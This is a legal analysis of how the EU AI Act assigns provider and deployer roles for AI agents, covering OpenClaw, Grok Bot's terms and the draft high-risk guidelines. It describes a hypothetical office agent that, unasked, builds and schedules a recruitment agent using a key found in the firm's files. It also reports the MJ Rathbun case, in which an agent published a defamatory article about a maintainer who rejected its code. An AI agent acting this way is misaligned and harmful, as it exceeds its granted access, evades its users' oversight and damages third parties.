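*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven legal and policy frameworks with the developer documentation of six AI companies, and concludes that the regulators' definitions do not capture how agents work. It argues that the EU AI Act's separation between provider and deployer "collapses" for agents. In its example, a deployer takes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and connects it to a live database. The deployer also runs the model in a loop written with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The paper argues that this deployer has fundamentally altered what the system can do, and that the Act does not make clear who is responsible for the resulting behaviour.

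The example is realistic, but the Act does cover it. The company is a legal person that developed an AI system by combining a model with other components, then put that system into service for its own use. It is therefore both the provider and the deployer of the system. Eight months later, Digitalisierung & Recht reached the same conclusion about internal agents in the same situation, and it also names the company as provider if it offers the agent to customers under its own name. Article 3(68) calls such a company a "downstream provider", defined as the provider of a system that integrates an AI model, including a model "provided by another entity based on contractual relations". An open licence is arguably not a contractual relation, but Article 3(3) does not require one for a company to be a provider.

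The mistake seems to come from the word "provider". The Act has a provider for the model and a provider for the system, and CMS stresses that these can be different companies with duties at both levels. The Act also lets one company be provider and deployer at once. Osmond and Jego describe the provider in one passage as the developer of the system and in another as "the creator of the foundational model". If the second were the Act's definition, the company that wrote the loop could only be a deployer, and the roles would indeed not fit.

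A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's risk depends more on its standing instructions, its permissions and the isolation of its environment than on the model. A company that writes its own agent loop controls all three and is rightly the provider. A company that buys a finished agent and gives it write access to the customer database may raise the risk just as much, but it normally remains a deployer. The provider of a high-risk agent has to plan for such choices and describe proper use in its instructions, but nobody has that duty for agents that aren't high-risk.

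### An internal agent on a rented model

Suppose that, instead of licensing the office agent, the logistics firm has its one programmer rent access to a model and write a short scaffold, and the operations manager uses the result for correspondence. By the reasoning above, the firm is both provider and deployer. The model's maker remains the provider of the model.

The requirement that a provider act under its own name or trademark looks awkward here, since firms don't normally brand a tool that one colleague uses. A firm could argue that its nameless agent has no provider, but this would probably fail, because Article 3(3) includes own-use systems through "putting into service", and most of them carry no brand. Digitalisierung & Recht assumes that a company releases its internal agent under its own name.

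According to the Commission, an employer that only buys access to a model, for example by giving its staff licences for one already on the EU market, is not the model's provider and need not check its compliance. *Responsible AI in Business* seems to conflict with this, because it generally regards a company that runs an unmodified language model on its own servers for its staff as a provider. The two positions are compatible if the company is the provider of a system rather than of the model. The company did not develop the model, and under the Commission's guidelines, copying a model onto a customer's own machines is one way for the model's maker to place it on the market. But a company that adds an interface and access to its files has built a system, and it is the provider of that system.

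Some vendors let customers create an agent by describing its job in a text box and ticking the tools it may use. These customers are harder to classify. The customer chooses the job and perhaps the name, but the vendor's scaffold runs the agent on the vendor's servers, and the customer cannot change the loop. The better view is that the customer is configuring the vendor's system and is not its provider, unless it gives the agent a high-risk purpose and so becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The Act does not draw this line, and the Commission's promised guidelines on the supply chain would be the natural place to draw it.

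Most internal agents are not high-risk, so the firm usually takes on few duties as provider, mainly the transparency duties of Article 50. But if the programmer builds an agent to rank job applicants, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system from the first day under Article 3(3) alone, and from 2 December 2027 it would have to complete a conformity assessment for a tool with a single user. If it had bought a finished recruitment agent, the vendor would have had to do the assessment. Product law normally accepts this difference because the firm that designs a machine controls the design. The difference is harder to accept for agents, because a small firm can now build one in an afternoon and may not notice that it has become a manufacturer.

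### OpenClaw and the agent nobody sells whole

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first published it in late 2025. The user connects it to a model of their choice, such as one from Anthropic or OpenAI, and can add "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that anyone may write and share. No company supplies the whole agent, which exists only once the user has put it together.

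The model's maker is easy to classify. It supplies a general-purpose AI model and is the provider of that model, whatever its customers attach to it.

The maintainers of the framework meet some of the conditions. They developed the software and published it under the project's name, and it does not matter that they charge nothing. But OpenClaw cannot infer anything without a model, so it is arguably a component and not yet an AI system. A regulator might reply that a cordless drill is still a drill when sold without a battery, and that the maintainers designed the software only for use with a model. Even if OpenClaw is an AI system, placing it on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is doubtful that volunteers who share code meet that condition. Article 2(12) also excludes free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, involve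 a prohibited practice or fall under Article 50. Article 50 could apply because an agent that writes to strangers on its user's behalf interacts directly with people. If the maintainers count as a provider, the Commission's examples for models suggest that the role usually falls to whoever coordinates the project.

Skill authors fit the definition less well. A skill is a set of instructions, often with a script, and is not an AI system by itself. Its author supplies a component, and Article 25(4) exempts components under an open-source licence. The website that hosts the skills is not a provider either, if the Commission's example of a developer uploading a model to someone else's repository also applies to skills. An author who publishes a skill for ranking job applicants is more likely to count as a provider. Article 25(1) covers any "other third-party", so the author arguably becomes the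 provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of an existing one. That argument requires an AI system already on the market, and OpenClaw may not qualify.

That leaves the user, who selected the model, installed the skills and set the permissions. A self-employed recruiter who screens candidates with the agent has developed a system from ready-made parts and put it into service for their own use. The recruiter is therefore both provider and deployer, with the full set of high-risk duties. The definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, but the definition of provider does not, so on a literal reading someone who assembles an agent to sort their holiday photos is still its provider. No authority is likely to pursue this, and one can avoid the result by holding that a private person who installs software at home does not release anything "under its own name".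 The exemption for personal use is narrow in any case, since Digitalisierung & Recht points out that the Act applies as soon as someone uses an agent for a club.

For a private user, then, the model's maker may be the only participant with any duties. This follows from rules that legislators wrote to protect hobbyists and people who give software away. As a result, nobody has to examine a personal agent's combination of model, framework and skills. But a company that sells OpenClaw as a ready-made service under its own brand is a provider, because it meets every condition of Article 3(3).

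### An agent that builds another agent

Companies already use coding agents to write software, including new agents. The provider is easy to identify when a person gave the order. If the logistics firm's programmer tells a coding agent to build a customer-service agent, and the firm puts the new agent on its website, the firm is the provider, whether it is described as having developed the agent or having had it developed. The coding agent's vendor is not the new agent's provider, because it only supplied the tool.

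Now suppose nobody gave the order. After the third vacancy in a month, the office agent in the hiring example decides a permanent solution would be quicker. It writes a separate recruitment agent with its own scaffold, gives it access to the model with a key found in the firm's files, and schedules it to run every night. The operations manager learns of this in the spring.

Unlike the three subagents, the new agent runs outside the vendor's scaffold, and the vendor can neither see it nor switch it off. It is a separate system under the test of separate control that Sun and colleagues propose. That counts against treating the vendor as its provider, as does the fact that the vendor never released the agent under its own brand.

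The firm is the more plausible provider. The work happened on its computers, with its permissions, and for its benefit. For models, the Commission asks under whose authority the development took place, and applying that question here also points to the firm. But the wording of the definitions is harder to fit. To have something developed ordinarily means to ask for it. Putting a system into service for one's own use "for its intended purpose" implies that a person intended a purpose, and a firm that did not know the agent existed had no purpose for it.

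This can be solved from the moment of discovery. If the manager keeps the recruitment agent running, the firm has adopted it, and it is then hard to deny that the firm uses its own system for a purpose it knows. For the winter months before that, either "has developed" must be read broadly enough to cover everything a company's software builds with the company's permissions, or a system ranked job applicants without any provider. A court would have good reason to choose the broad reading, since a company could otherwise escape the provider's duties by not checking what its software builds. The firm could answer that it had bought an office agent and never agreed to become a manufacturer. It would have a fair complaint against the vendor for supplying an agent that could do this unasked, but that complaint concerns the vendor's own product and does not make the vendor the provider of the recruitment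 agent.

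## Who counts as the deployer

The logistics firm in the hiring example deliberately became a user when it licensed the office agent and gave it a job, though it might also become a provider without meaning to. For a forklift, the deployer would be the warehouse that employs the driver. With an agent, the user states a goal and the software carries out the work, so it is less clear what a person must still do to count as using it.

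### What "under its authority" means

*Obligations on deployers*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, quotes the definition in Article 3(4). A deployer is a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is part of "a personal non-professional activity". Software cannot be a deployer, just as it cannot be a provider, so the main agent does not become the deployer of the subagents it starts.

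The Act does not define "authority". If it meant command over what the system does, the logistics firm would be a weak candidate for deployer, because its manager typed one instruction and the agent chose the job board, the scoring criteria and the ten people to invite. On that reading, the case for calling anyone the deployer would weaken as an agent gained freedom, and a fully autonomous agent would have no deployer.

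The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, take a different view. They define authority as "assuming responsibility over the decision to deploy the system" and over how it is actually used, including its outputs. The deployer does not always need technical control, provided that it decides how the system is used and for what purposes. The German text of the Act, which is as authentic as the other language versions, supports this view. As Digitalisierung & Recht renders it, a deployer is someone who uses a system "in eigener Verantwortung" (on their own responsibility).

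The word "how" in the Commission's explanation is still hard to apply, because the firm decided what the agent was for that week but the agent decided most of how to do it. The best answer is that letting the agent choose its own steps is itself a decision about how to use the system. The manager made that decision when she approved access to email and calendars and let the agent run without checking back. The definition also concerns use of a system, not each act the system performs, so if the agent did something on Wednesday that nobody wanted, the firm was still using it that day.

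The deployer is the firm, not the manager. According to the Commission, employees who act under a company's instructions and control are not separate deployers, and a company remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. An employee who secretly runs a private agent for work, against the firm's rules, is a harder case. The firm can argue this use was never under its authority, and the employee cannot claim it was personal, so the employee may be the deployer.

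### The deployer's duties and the person watching

If ranking applicants makes the office agent high-risk, its deployer will have further duties from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the official text. The main duties differ in the human attention they require.

| Duty | Does it require someone to watch the agent? |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions (26(1)) | No. The firm can do most of this through settings and staff rules. |
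| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it (26(2)) | Partly. They need a chance to step in before an act takes effect. |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls the data (26(4)) | No, but an agent that gathers its own data leaves the deployer less control. |
| Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend risky use (26(5)) | Not at every step, but someone has to notice. |
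| Keep the automatic logs under the deployer's control for at least six months (26(6)) | No. |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work (26(7)) | No, but the firm must know in advance that the use will happen. |
| Tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them (26(11)) | No, but the firm must know that it does. |

None of these duties requires a person to approve every step. Human oversight comes closest, because Article 14 obliges the provider to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output and stop the system. A person cannot do this for 20 subagents by reading their work as it happens, but most of an agent's steps affect no one and do not need such close review. In the hiring example, the step that mattered was using the script's scores to choose ten of the 120 applicants. Given the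 script and the list, one person could have questioned the deduction for employment gaps within ten minutes, before any invitation went out.

An ordinary permission request would not have achieved this. If the scaffold had prompted the manager to approve emailing ten people, she would probably have agreed, because the request would not have shown her how the agent chose them. Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have the necessary competence and authority, but the provider decides what the overseer can see, so effective oversight depends at least as much on the provider as on the deployer.

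The duties that depend on foresight fit agents worst. A firm must tell applicants that a system is helping to decide about them, which is easy if it buys a recruitment tool but hard if its general agent unexpectedly starts ranking applicants. The duty to follow the vendor's instructions is also hard to apply, because the vendor wrote none for recruitment. A firm can partly solve these problems by forbidding the agent certain tasks or requiring it to report before it starts assessing people, but Article 26 does not expressly require either measure for an agent whose use is not yet high-risk.

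### Deployers and data controllers

The firm also has a role under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which does not depend on the AI Act's timetable. Under the GDPR, the "controller" is whoever "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data", alone or jointly with others. A company that processes data on a controller's behalf is a "processor". The Commission describes a deployer as someone who decides for what purposes and how to use a system. That sounds much like a controller, and in most offices the same company will be both deployer and controller.

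A controller, however, is responsible for a particular processing of personal data, whatever the technology, while a deployer is responsible for its use of an AI system, whether or not the system handles personal data. In the hiring example, the firm is the controller for the 120 applications even if the office agent never becomes high-risk, so in December 2026 it must have a legal basis for using them, inform the applicants and answer their requests for access. The vendor is normally the firm's processor. If it used the applications to improve its own product, it would be a controller for that use, but that would not make it a deployer of the firm's agent.

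Data protection law has also dealt more with people who set a purpose and leave the details to someone else. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the Court of Justice held that a public health body could be a controller if it had taken part in determining the purposes and means, even if it had processed no data itself and had not expressly agreed to the particular operations. The case is only an analogy, because the health body had dealt with a software company rather than with software. But it makes it hard for the logistics firm to argue that it is not the controller because the agent decided on its own to look at where applicants live.

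The GDPR allows two organisations to be joint controllers, which must agree on who does what. The AI Act has no rule on joint deployers. Two companies that together decide how to use one agent may both be deployers under Article 3(4) of the AI Act, but Article 26 of that Act does not require them to divide the duties between them.

### Whether an agent must say for whom it acts

Article 50(1) already covers the invitations in the hiring example. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission counts writing and sending messages to people as direct interaction if they can respond. The applicants can respond, so the office agent's emails have to make clear that an AI system sent them. The duty falls on the vendor as provider, and the firm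 has no matching duty under Article 50(1).

Under the main rule for agents, in paragraph 31 of the Commission's guidelines, providers must design them to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission justifies this by the need to know where an act came from, who delegated the authority for it and who is accountable. A provider that cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people should build and instruct it to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. Exchanges between agents are exempt if no person is meant to see the output.

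In the hiring example, the invitation should therefore state that an AI agent is writing for the logistics firm. Article 50 also requires AI-generated content to be marked in a machine-readable form. Mishcon de Reya explains that this duty applies to an agent's content that people can perceive and not to its intermediate processing, so it would cover the job advert but not the briefs for the subagents.

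The requirement to name the person behind the agent has a weak legal basis. Slaughter and May's *EU Clarifies AI Transparency Duties as Deadline Looms*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the requirement is new in the guidelines and not express in the Act. Article 50(1) only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. A provider whose agent disclosed that it was AI but named nobody could argue that the Commission cannot add a duty through guidelines it describes as non-binding. The Commission's better argument is that people who do not know whom an agent represents cannot make the informed decision that the rule exists to protect. A court could go either way, though the wording favours the provider.

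According to the European Commission's cover note of 20 July, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission had approved only the content of the draft guidelines, which would apply once it had formally adopted them in all languages. Its publication page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the text in 23 languages and describes the guidelines as adopted.

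### Private users

Article 2(10), like Article 3(4), exempts private users. In the text given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it exempts deployers from their duties under the Act when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of published answers, treats an activity as professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or is otherwise acting in a business, trade, occupation or freelance job.

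The line between private and professional activity works well when the user chooses the activity. Someone who tells an agent to sell an old bicycle is acting privately, while someone who has it sell second-hand clothes every week is a deployer. But an agent can move its user across the line. Asked to "make some money from the things in the attic", it might open an online shop, sell everything within two weeks and begin buying more stock. The user now benefits regularly, despite having decided nothing since the first instruction. They should count as a deployer, at the latest, once they notice the income and let the agent continue. Whether they count earlier depends on whether an activity can become professional without the person intending it, which the Commission's examples do not cover.

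The consequences are small for most agents, because the deployer of an agent that is not high-risk has few duties. These are mainly to help its staff understand AI and to label deepfakes and certain published texts.

### Grok Bot and the caller of record

The *Grok Bot Terms* show how a vendor divides responsibility when it writes the rules. They cover xAI's Grok Bot, an agent that makes phone calls for its users, and appear on the website of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. Under the terms, the customer authorises every action that users request, approve or permit, including those the bot "initiates autonomously" within the access it has. The customer is "the caller of record", must obtain the consent of the people called, and must use human review before allowing external communications. The vendor provides approval controls "as aids only" and accepts no liability when they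 fail.

In the EU, a company that used Grok Bot to ring its suppliers would be a deployer because it chose to use the bot and decided what to use it for. The phrase "caller of record" would not affect that. The terms do resemble the Commission's reading of authority, since both attribute an agent's unrequested acts to the party that granted the permissions. The Act can also apply to users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, so a Texan importer whose bot phoned a supplier in Hamburg would probably be a deployer too.

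The terms go further than the Act by making the customer responsible for everything, but the vendor could not transfer its own duty under Article 50(1) by contract. According to the European Commission, the provider must ensure that people are informed, whoever the deployers or other users are. Grok Bot seems to mostly meet this duty. Its calls include an announcement that they come from a virtual assistant acting on the customer's behalf, which the customer may not switch off. But Digitalisierung & Recht, relying on early analyses of the guidelines, reports that a general label such as "assistant" is not enough. That objection has some force for phone calls, because "virtual assistant" is also the job title of people who do office work remotely.

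The customer might have one disclosure duty of its own, because Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission treats audio as a deepfake if it resembles a person who could plausibly exist and would falsely appear authentic. A lifelike artificial voice could qualify if the listener isn't told it is artificial. It is much less likely to qualify if the provider clearly announces this, so the announcement would usually protect the customer too.

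When a private person uses the bot, only the provider has duties, and identifying the provider may take some effort. The *Grok Bot Terms* define the provider only as the entity that supplies the bot under the customer's agreement. SpaceXSI's consumer contract, the *Terms of Service* (2026), names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

A case from February 2026 was a harder test of the idea of a responsible user. An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who can show that they understand each contribution. Willison (2026), a programmer, reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice".

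Longterm Wiki's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's first post on the incident, describes how the agent searched his past contributions, looked up personal information about him, and published an article that accused him of acting out of ego and fear of competition. The article mixed invented details with facts. In a follow-up, Shambaugh wrote that nobody had yet claimed the agent and that he could not tell whether a person had ordered the attack. He also found that an Ars Technica article about the case contained quotations he had never written, which the outlet later admitted AI had fabricated.

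The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He had told it to schedule its own work finding projects and proposing code. He said that he neither ordered the article nor read it before publication, and that his messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want". The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. The only evidence for the operator's role is his own account, though Shambaugh found it credible.

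On the Commission's reading of authority, the operator was clearly the one using the agent. He decided to run it, gave it accounts and a purpose, and could have stopped it on any of those six days. He lacked control over some of its configuration, but on this reading authority does not depend on technical control. The agent's personality file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and in a statement quoted on the discussion forum Hacker News, he said he could not tell which version of which model had introduced or changed some of them.

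He would probably still not have been a deployer in the EU, because nothing suggests that he earned money from the experiment. This holds even though the article was public and aimed at a stranger. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include an individual who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. If he had run the agent for his business, he would have been a deployer, but Article 26 would not have applied if the agent was not high-risk. In that case, he would at most have had to label the article as AI-generated, and only if it informed the public on a matter of public interest.

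The GDPR has a different exemption, for "purely personal or household" activity. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice refused this exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. If the GDPR applied to the operator, he would therefore probably be the controller of the data about Shambaugh that his agent published, even though he was not a deployer. National defamation law could also apply.

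Shambaugh's immediate problem was not knowing whom to hold responsible. Paragraph 31 of the guidelines is meant to prevent this, but it would have done little here, even if the events had taken place in the EU after August. The paragraph addresses providers, and a personal agent that its user assembled from free parts may have no provider except that user. The duty to make the agent name its operator would then fall on the operator, who in this case wanted to stay anonymous.

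### When one agent hires another firm's agent

Suppose the office agent in the hiring example is short of time and buys a screening service from a second company. That company's agent phones all 120 applicants and returns a score for each. The office agent pays with the firm's card and invites the ten applicants with the highest scores. The manager has not heard of the second company.

Whether the logistics firm also deploys the screening agent depends on what it bought. The European Commission explains that a company that hires an advertising agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. If the screening company sells finished scores and sets its own questions, it is both provider and deployer of its agent, and the logistics firm is only its customer. If it sells access to the agent and the logistics firm sets the questions and pass mark, the logistics firm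 is the deployer, as with any rented software.

This case is complicated because software made the buyer's choices. The office agent might order the screening agent to ask about night shifts and reject anyone below 60 points, and the firm could reply that it never assumed responsibility for a system it did not know about. That reply should fail when the order contains instructions on how to judge people, because those instructions are decisions about how to use the screening agent. The office agent made them with access that the firm had granted, and the law could not attribute them to anyone else. Otherwise a firm could avoid being the deployer by letting one agent instruct another.

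The reply is stronger when the order says only "screen these applicants". Slaughter and May note that the advertising example raises the question of how involved a company will want to be with suppliers that use AI. A firm normally has to make some effort to avoid knowing that a supplier uses AI, but an agent can buy the service without anyone at the firm being told. Even then, the applicants still have a deployer, because the firm is using the office agent that turned the scores into invitations. But the screening company, not the firm, oversees the phone calls and keeps the logs.

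The European Commission's guidelines on disclosure address part of this. The two agents can negotiate without identifying themselves, since no person takes part. The screening agent must tell each applicant that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. The guidelines do not specify whom an agent should name when another agent hired it, but applicants need to hear the logistics firm's name, because they applied there. The office agent should also identify itself to the manager at key steps, including when it relies on the output of another AI system. If the vendor has built it to do so, she learns before Friday that another company's software produced the scores, and the firm can no longer claim that it didn't know.

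## Intended purpose when the agent chooses its own steps

The vendor's office agent ranked 120 job applicants, a use listed in Annex III. The agent is a high-risk AI system only if recruitment was part of its "intended purpose", and no document from the vendor or the logistics firm mentions recruitment. Lawyers disagree about whose intention counts when the documents don't cover a use, and if an agent chose the use itself, there may be no human intention behind it.

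### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An authority can therefore establish the intended purpose from these materials without proving what anyone at the provider was thinking.

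Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, forklift manufacturers know that warehouse staff sometimes stand on the forks to change a light bulb. They have to allow for this in the design and the warnings, but lifting people does not become part of the forklift's intended purpose.

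In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats the intended purpose as the only thing that decides whether a system falls under Annex III. The provider must make that assessment before release. Foreseeable misuse matters only for systems that are already high-risk, whose providers must also evaluate its risks. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that foreseeable misuse does not in itself become part of the intended purpose. The vendor of an ordinary office agent can therefore foresee that customers will use it to rank job applicants and still have no high-risk duties, provided that this use counts as misuse.

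An agent's own choices fit poorly into Article 3(13). When the office agent decided to score the applicants, no person had behaved unexpectedly and no outside system had prompted it. The manager's vague instruction could count as the foreseeable human behaviour, but she used the agent exactly as advertised on the vendor's sales page.

### Which of the agent's steps count as recruitment

The purpose has to include a use listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission reads it broadly in the draft, counting scoring, ranking and shortlisting as evaluating candidates even if a person makes the final decision. The manager's interviews with the ten therefore do not take the ranking outside point 4(a).

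The draft treats a forklift permit and closeness to the place of work as neutral criteria only for distributing tasks among existing workers, under point 4(b), which would weaken any objection by the vendor that its scoring script mostly used neutral facts. For applicants, the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a background-check tool that flags unexplained employment gaps, and the script deducted points for gaps. The vendor also could not use the exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3), because it is not available to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's performance at work, reliability or location, which fairly describes what the script did.

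The job advert is a less clear case, since posting it on a job board that anyone can visit is not targeted advertising. But the Commission exempts a tool that writes a job description from requirements a recruiter has set, and treats a tool that works out the necessary qualifications itself as high-risk. The manager set no requirements, so the subagent that wrote the advert must have chosen them. On this reading, the agent fell under Annex III before anyone applied.

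A system that only schedules interviews or acknowledges applications is exempt. A vendor that wants to stay out of point 4(a) has to keep its agent from setting the requirements and judging the candidates, so it does not have to ban everything to do with hiring.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

In paragraph 12 of the draft's general part, the European Commission addresses systems whose documents present them as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If a system's documents "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The draft singles out cases in which the system is capable of such uses and the provider could have expected them.

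Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the excluded use.

Under paragraph 12, the agent in the hiring example would be a high-risk system from the first sale. The vendor sells it for general office work without excluding recruitment, and offices hire people, so a customer was bound to use it for hiring eventually. The vendor would be the agent's provider, and the logistics firm would be an ordinary deployer.

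Nothing in the vendor's documents excludes marking exams, assessing creditworthiness or any other listed use that the agent could manage, so its conformity assessment would have to cover those as well as recruitment. Hardly any vendor could do that. Vendors are therefore more likely to respond to paragraph 12 with carefully worded exclusions than with conformity assessments. WSGR Data Advisor already recommends that providers avoid language promoting high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system.

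Commentators disagree about how far the paragraph goes. The title of a post by Smith (2026), *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, states the broadest reading. Industry critics reach a similar conclusion and object that nearly every general-purpose model would be high-risk, because a general model can be used for any task and merely being able to do a high-risk one would be enough. The blogger abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, calls this a straw man.

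The critics are wrong about what triggers paragraph 12, which depends on how the provider presents the system and not on capability alone. The paragraph also applies to systems, while the Act regulates models separately. But the critics are right that general agents are high-risk by default. Vendors normally advertise these agents as general, and paragraph 12 treats a system advertised that way without qualification as high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a presumption that the provider has to rebut.

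### Whether paragraph 12 fits the Act

Because the guidelines are not binding, a vendor could challenge paragraph 12 in court. The Commission's best argument is that it is only interpreting what the provider wrote. A vendor that advertises an agent for any office task has specified every office task, including ranking job applicants. Similarly, if a manufacturer advertised a forklift for lifting anything, an authority could reasonably ask whether it was safe for lifting people.

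The vendor could answer that Article 3(12) requires a use that the provider has specified, including its context and conditions, and that a provider that doesn't mention a use hasn't specified it. It could add that the Commission reverses the role of foreseeability in the Act. Under Article 3(13), a use can be foreseeable and still fall outside the intended purpose, whereas under the Commission's paragraph 12, being foreseeable helps bring a use within that purpose.

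Article 25(2), which requires the original provider to help a new one, gives the vendor a further argument. That duty falls away only if the original provider has ruled out high-risk changes, so the legislators evidently expected that some systems would not be high-risk even though their providers had not ruled out such changes. If paragraph 12 is right, this could be true of hardly any general-purpose system, because a general agent without clear exclusions would already be high-risk, and the vendor of one with clear exclusions would have no duty to help. The duty would remain useful mainly for narrow products, such as a translation tool that a customer turns into a language test for applicants.

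The Commission's reading is still tenable. It would be sensible to read paragraph 12 as covering vendors whose presentation describes a listed use in substance, even without naming it, but not every vendor that forgot to write an exclusion. The office agent's vendor would be a borderline case, since it promised help with documents and scheduling but never with decisions about people.

*Regulating AI Agents* says it was unclear whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing an agent's use in harmless terms, or whether authorities could look at how people actually deploy it. The article says the draft provides much-needed clarity, but the draft settles only part of the question. Authorities may look past a disclaimer to the rest of the provider's presentation. The Commission does not propose that they classify a system by what customers later do with it, and it ties the assessment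 to the time before release. DLA Piper nevertheless concludes that the draft's test for recruitment tools depends more on their effect in the deployment environment than on their stated purpose. That describes how a tool can influence a hiring decision, but the test applies only to tools with a recruitment purpose.

### Paragraph 12 and a real agent's terms

xAI's Grok Bot, the calling agent whose terms make the customer "the caller of record", shows how paragraph 12 could apply to a product on sale. Suppose xAI extended the calls from the United States to the EU, and a company had the bot ring applicants, question them about their experience and report which ones sounded suitable.

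The terms make the customer responsible for the bot's actions and require human review, but neither clause limits what the calls may be used for, as the European Commission asks. The Commission also states in the draft that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. An express ban on calls that assess job applicants would carry more weight, but only if xAI's sales pages and examples were consistent with it.

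xAI could argue that paragraph 12 does not cover its bot at all, since the paragraph requires a generality of contexts and functions. A tool that makes phone calls works in many contexts but arguably has one function. That argument would weaken with every other task the bot could perform, and it is not open to the vendor of a general office agent.

For other vendors, marketing may be a bigger problem than terms of service. According to DLA Piper, many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch Annex III. Such a provider cannot rely on a carve-out in its terms of service. This is the easiest part of paragraph 12 to defend, because a use that the provider advertises is intended on any reading of Article 3(12).

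### Whether the user decides the purpose

DLA Piper also sets out a competing view of general tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey (an assistant for lawyers). On this view, the user defines the intended purpose because the user decides what to do with the tool. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on the provider's duties.

Defining an agent's intended purpose by what its user intends matches how people use such tools, but it conflicts with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended "by the provider". The user's intention can only count through Article 25(1)(c). Under that provision, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider by modifying a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The provision expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, but it only covers systems that are already on the market or in service and have not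 been classified as high-risk.

DLA Piper believes the draft largely confirms that the user bears the burden, but that paragraph 12 may complicate matters for vendors. The conflict is more serious than this suggests. If the vendor's silence means that recruitment was part of the intended purpose, a customer who recruits with the agent has not changed that purpose. Article 25(1)(c) then does not apply and the burden stays with the vendor, because the user can become the provider only where the original purpose did not include the high-risk use.

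The vendor's wording therefore makes a large difference to the logistics firm. The table assumes that the high-risk duties already apply and that the manager's instruction was enough to change the agent's purpose.

| Reading | Vendor's documents are silent on recruitment | Vendor's documents consistently exclude assessing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Only uses that the provider specified count | The firm becomes the provider, and the vendor must help it with documents and access | The firm becomes the provider, without a right to the vendor's help |
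| Paragraph 12 | The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and the firm is its deployer | The firm becomes the provider, without a right to the vendor's help |
| The user decides the purpose (DLA Piper) | The firm becomes the provider, and the vendor must help it | The firm becomes the provider, without a right to the vendor's help |

A careful vendor does best under every reading, because a few consistent sentences in its documents excluding high-risk uses can keep its system out of the high-risk category and free the vendor from the duty to help. The exclusion at least gives the firm a warning, which it did not have when the manual left the use out.

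### How much use changes the purpose

The table's second assumption is open to dispute because the Act does not define what counts as modifying an intended purpose. Any use outside the vendor's purpose could be called either misuse or a modification. If it is misuse, the system remains outside the high-risk category and nobody has high-risk duties, but if it is a modification, the law treats the user as a manufacturer.

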